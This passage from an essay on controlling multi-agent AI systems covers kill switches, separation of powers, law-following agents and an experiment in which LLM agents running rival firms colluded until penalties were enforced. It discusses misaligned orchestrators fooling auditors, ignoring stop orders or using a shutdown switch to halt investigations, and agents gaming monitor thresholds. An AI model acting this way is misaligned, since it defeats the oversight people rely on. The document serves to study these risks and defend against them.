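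The same reasoning applies to smaller abuses. Suppose an executive wants to destroy evidence before an inspection, and the job takes 1,000 employees. If each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 99.996%. If 1,000 copies of a model with the same 1% chance do the work, and all make the same choice, the chance is only 1%. People often obey bad orders too, and their decisions are not independent, so the real difference is smaller. But a firm that replaces its staff with copies of one model still loses many separate chances of a refusal.

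Nobody has tested this argument by experiment, and doing so would be hard. The argument rests on how people have seized power in the past and on a forecast of which jobs AI will take over.

The two dangers can also combine. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the essay argues that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power, because the person would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

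### Agents that refuse and people who share control

One reply is to build the refusal into the agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Such agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains. An article on the legal site Lawfare applies the idea to government, where agents in high-stakes work would have to refuse orders that violate constitutional or criminal law. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe calls the alternative "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they will break the law for the person they serve.

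According to Belshaw, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that the document plays a crucial role in training, so the refusal should not depend on a customer's instructions.

An agent that judges the order and not just the sender could resist both a rogue orchestrator and a rogue executive. But it has to recognize the harm, which is difficult when the order is split into pieces that are each harmless on their own. An agent that judges orders by whether they are legal would also carry out a harmful order that is legal.

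Whoever trains the model can train the refusal out again. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it will need to change as circumstances do. That is sensible for a young document, but a rule gives limited protection against an author who can easily rewrite it.

Another reply is to share control among several people. Suppose a dangerous order needs the approval of three out of five directors, and each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single director. Firms could similarly spread an automated decision across several orchestrators, using voting methods that still work when some of them send false messages, as in the Byzantine generals problem.

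Aghion and Tirole's discussion of multiple superiors suggests two ways this might fail. If the superiors share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others. If their interests differ, each has more reason to investigate and to use a veto, but a clever subordinate might play them off against one another. Writing a separate briefing for each director would make this easier for an orchestrator, so the directors should all receive the same one.

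### Five powers

"Control" of an agent system covers at least five powers: assigning work, granting access to data and tools, allocating money and computing power, auditing, and stopping. In their simplest forms, the three architectures distribute them like this:

| Power | Central hierarchy | Divisions | Decentralized structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | The orchestrator | Each division's lead | The agents, by agreement |
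| Granting access | The orchestrator, which passes on its own access | The central office sets limits, and leads grant access within them | The owner of each resource |
| Allocating money and computing power | The orchestrator | The central office | Each agent's owner |
| Auditing | Checkers that the orchestrator chooses | The central office | Other agents and independent overseers |
| Stopping | The orchestrator, or whoever runs it | The central office, for any division | Each owner, for its own agents |

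In the simplest hierarchy, whoever captures the orchestrator gets all five powers. The central office of a divisional system has most of them but cannot assign work. In a decentralized system, no agent starts with much power over the others, but one can acquire some, as the coordinator on OpenAI's message board did when it began assigning work.

A hierarchy can divide powers among several parties. An orchestrator can assign work while a separate program grants access, people set the budget and an auditor reports directly to those people. Assigning and auditing are the most important pair to separate, because an agent that does both can order something harmful and then certify that nothing is wrong. Barings let Nick Leeson both make trades and run the office that settled them, which allowed him to hide his losses.

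Suppose that stealing customer data takes an orchestrator to order it, a gatekeeper to open the database and an auditor to overlook the theft. If one agent does all three jobs and has a 5% chance of being bad, the risk of theft is 5%. If three agents do them and each independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance that all three are bad is 1 in 8,000. The real risk is higher, because a bad orchestrator can fool honest agents. If it can fool an honest gatekeeper or auditor 30% of the time, the risk is about 0.6%, roughly a ninth of the risk with one agent. But if all three agents run on one model and always go bad together, the risk returns to 5%.

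Requiring approval slows the system down. If the gatekeeper and the auditor each take five seconds to approve an action, a job with 1,000 actions in sequence takes almost three hours longer. Requiring approval only for the riskiest 1% reduces the delay to 100 seconds. If a person must also spend ten minutes on each of those ten actions, the delay rises to more than an hour and a half. A firm that wants its agents to run at full speed will be tempted to give the gatekeeper's and auditor's powers back to the orchestrator.

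### Stopping all or part of a system

People are more likely to stop a system if stopping it is cheap. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate may start a project without approval and the superior may halt it later at a cost. The superior steps in only when the expected loss exceeds that cost. Suppose halting all ten of the software firm's divisions costs $100,000 a day and halting one costs $10,000. An alert suggests a 20% chance that the payroll division will cause a $200,000 loss, so the expected loss is $40,000. A sensible manager would halt the payroll division, but would let it keep running if the only option were to halt all ten.

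Halting one division works only if the others can manage without it. If nine of them use its login service, halting it in effect halts them too. The firm should test each division's off switch in advance, during a quiet hour, to find such dependencies.

The switch must also work on agents that ignore a message asking them to stop, or that never receive it because a bad orchestrator doesn't pass it on. Cancelling the agents' credentials and cutting their network connections works without cooperation from the agents or the orchestrator.

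It should take fewer people to stop a system than to restart it. Suppose five people hold the switch and each has a 50% chance of being reachable within ten minutes. If any one of them can use it, there is a 97% chance that someone can act in time. If three have to agree, the chance falls to 50%. But if each has a 5% chance of misusing the switch, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five will. A reasonable compromise is to let one person pause the system for an hour and require two others to extend the pause.

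A universal switch is a single point of control. An attacker who steals it can demand a ransom from the firm. If the switch also turns off the monitors, a misaligned orchestrator could use it to halt an investigation. The monitors and logs should therefore run separately. A firm might also require several people for a full shutdown but let one person stop a single division.

In a decentralized system with many owners, there may be no such switch. If 1,000 agents belong to 200 owners and 95% of the owners obey a request to stop, the other ten owners' agents, about 50 in all, will still be running. A permission that expires unless somebody renews it is more promising, because stopping an agent then requires no action from its owner. The safety certificates that Tomašev and colleagues propose would work this way if they expired quickly.

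If permissions last an hour, an agent would keep running for an average of 30 minutes after the issuers stopped renewing them. In that time, a system as fast as Cursor's newer swarm at its peak could make 1.8 million changes to the code. Five-minute permissions would reduce this to 150,000, but then even a short failure of the renewal service would stop the whole system. Having several independent issuers would make such a failure less likely, but any one of them could keep a harmful agent running unless renewal required a majority.

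### Rules enforced from outside the agents

Pierucci and colleagues propose Institutional AI, which is meant to control agents without relying on their values or on a boss. A public document, the manifest, lists the rules, the evidence needed to establish a violation and the penalty for each violation. A detector called the Oracle monitors the agents, and an enforcer called the Controller applies the penalties and records them in a log that nobody can rewrite. An active agent might be warned, then fined, then suspended, and it can regain its active status by behaving well.

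Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and written instructions tell an agent what it ought to do but attach no "or else". Their aim is to make violations unprofitable. In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) apply this to firms that might collude. Colluding does not pay if

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, *S* is the cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $100 and the system catches it one time in four, the penalty has to cost at least $400.

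To test the proposal, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had two agents run rival firms that each made the same two products. Every round, the agents chose how much of each to produce, and higher output meant lower prices. They could not talk, but they could collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to the rival. The researchers used three models, in matching and mixed pairs, and ran each condition 90 times:

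| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| A written ban in the instructions | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Rules with enforcement | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban had almost no effect on collusion on average, and collusion between two GPT-5 Mini agents increased under it. Enforcement reduced the average collusion score for all six pairings. This is good evidence that penalties can reduce collusion when instructions don't, at least for agents told to maximize profit.

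The rules corrected the agents more than they deterred them. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, some of which took a firm's entire profit for the round. The Oracle checked for some of the same signs of collusion that the researchers used to score the results, so the agents may have switched to forms of collusion that neither the Oracle nor the scoring would detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

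The experiment had two firms of equal rank and an honest enforcer, so it did not test a misaligned orchestrator. Fines would probably have little effect on one, because an orchestrator trying to copy the customer database may not be optimizing for money, and a single undetected success may be enough. Suspending the orchestrator could stop it, but in a central hierarchy this would also stop the assignment of new work, so the firm would need a replacement ready.

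### Who controls the enforcer

An enforcer that can audit, fine and suspend every agent has a good deal of power. It cannot formally assign work, but it could in effect order an agent to do a job if it can take all of the agent's profit for refusing.

The proposal has some protection against this. The manifest carries a digital fingerprint, so anyone with a copy can tell if the rules have changed. The Controller can apply only the penalties listed in the manifest, under the conditions set there. In the experiment, the Controller rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the evidence of collusion had not lasted long enough.

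These measures make abuse visible, but they do not determine who writes the manifest or who may replace the Controller's software. A public manifest can still contain bad rules, and the owner of the computers could replace it with one that suits them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave to future research how to change the rules safely and how to separate powers within the institution. Krier likewise asks how to keep the branches of a government from colluding and who such systems ultimately answer to.

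The software firm could divide the enforcer as well. The board could approve the rules, an outside auditor could run the Oracle, and the security team could run the Controller. The program that issues credentials would then honour a suspension only if it cited a published rule and carried the auditor's signature. A corrupt security team could not suspend an honest division by itself, but it could still protect a bad one by doing nothing. To prevent that, the auditor would need the power to briefly pause a division on its own. Nobody has tested this arrangement on a large agent system, and each added signature would slow the response to an emergency.
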